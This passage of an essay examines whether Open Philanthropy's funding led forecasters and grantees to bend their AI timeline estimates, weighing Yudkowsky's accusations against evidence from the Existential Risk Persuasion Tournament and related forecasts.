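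The contest also fits poorly with his own cutoff, since it was held in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. He dismissed evidence that Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously after that release, arguing that doing so had become easy. If short timelines were respectable by then, and the judges wanted to look respectable, they had less reason to favor essays arguing for long ones.

Applicants also learn from a prize's results what the judges found persuasive, which may affect what they write next. To show this effect, someone would have to compare the same people's forecasts before and after the results.

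### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest behind the 2090 figure, is a better test of simple deference. If forecasters tell a funder what it wants to hear, superforecasters should have given answers close to Open Philanthropy's. Yudkowsky first cited the tournament to support his charge. He said a funder could hire superforecasters and get a forecast of a 1% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which AI did.

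Another commenter found this implausible, because the superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did. The superforecasters predicted that the largest training run would cost $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050, far below the $1 billion Cotra predicted for 2025. People trying to please Open Philanthropy would have given much higher numbers. The commenter also questioned the 1%, since the tournament's report implied that the superforecasters gave AI at least a 5% chance of gold by 2025.

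The gap between the superforecasters and the funder may be smaller than the 2090 figure suggests, because the superforecasters did not forecast that date themselves. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that their inputs lengthen timelines mainly because they expected almost no growth in spending. He thought they would probably have forecast more spending if they had accepted the model's estimates of how much computation was needed.

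Yudkowsky partly conceded, saying he should move somewhat toward thinking that the superforecasters had honestly produced a terrible forecast. He still suspected that they, or the organizations they worked with, had sensed that Open Philanthropy secretly wanted them to disagree with it by forecasting longer timelines. The commenter replied that one could as easily predict the reverse, since a funder might want forecasters with more extreme views than its own so that it looked moderate. A theory that can explain agreement or disagreement in either direction needs evidence about what the forecasters thought Open Philanthropy wanted, and neither Yudkowsky nor the commenter had any.

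The same exchange shows how easily people can miss a funder's involvement. The commenter cited a second set of forecasts that had also badly underestimated AI progress, and believed that Open Philanthropy hadn't paid for them. The researcher who commissioned those forecasts replied that Open Philanthropy had. The payment had probably gone directly to the forecasting company Hypermind, so it didn't show up when the commenter searched Open Philanthropy's grants for the researcher's name. The researcher also recalled that the pace of progress had surprised some very good AI forecasters, which supports the simpler explanation that most forecasters were wrong for their own reasons.

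The tournament is a limited test of what grantees do. A superforecaster who takes part in one tournament doesn't need Open Philanthropy to renew their salary, while a researcher living on its grants may. Superforecasters also come from outside the field, so their answers can't show whether the funder prefers AI researchers who share its views. Open Philanthropy funded a follow-up in April and May 2023, which was a serious attempt to understand disagreement. It put 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, nine of them superforecasters, in discussion with 11 experts who were worried about it. Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community had suggested the worried experts, so the funder helped choose who represented that side.

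### Shortening a timeline to win a grant

None of this testimony describes a grantee who claimed to expect AGI sooner than they really did in order to get money. Yudkowsky accuses people of leaning toward later dates, and the former CHAI researcher says only that grantees might have conformed. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, because anyone who had done it would have little reason to say so on a public forum.

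The incentive has also changed. In 2020, an applicant who wanted to match Open Philanthropy's public forecast would have named a date around 2050. In late 2026, an applicant to Coefficient Giving with the same aim would name a much earlier date, since the funder has said that shorter timelines are a reason it is giving faster. Evidence that grantees resisted the 2050 forecast doesn't show that they will resist the current incentive to name earlier dates.

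An investigator would need a private estimate from about the time of the grant proposal to tell whether someone had adjusted what they really believed when giving a forecast. Ord's 2017 exercise shows an easy way to collect one. Eight people wrote down their beliefs without seeing each other's answers, and Ord could still look up the dates eight years later.
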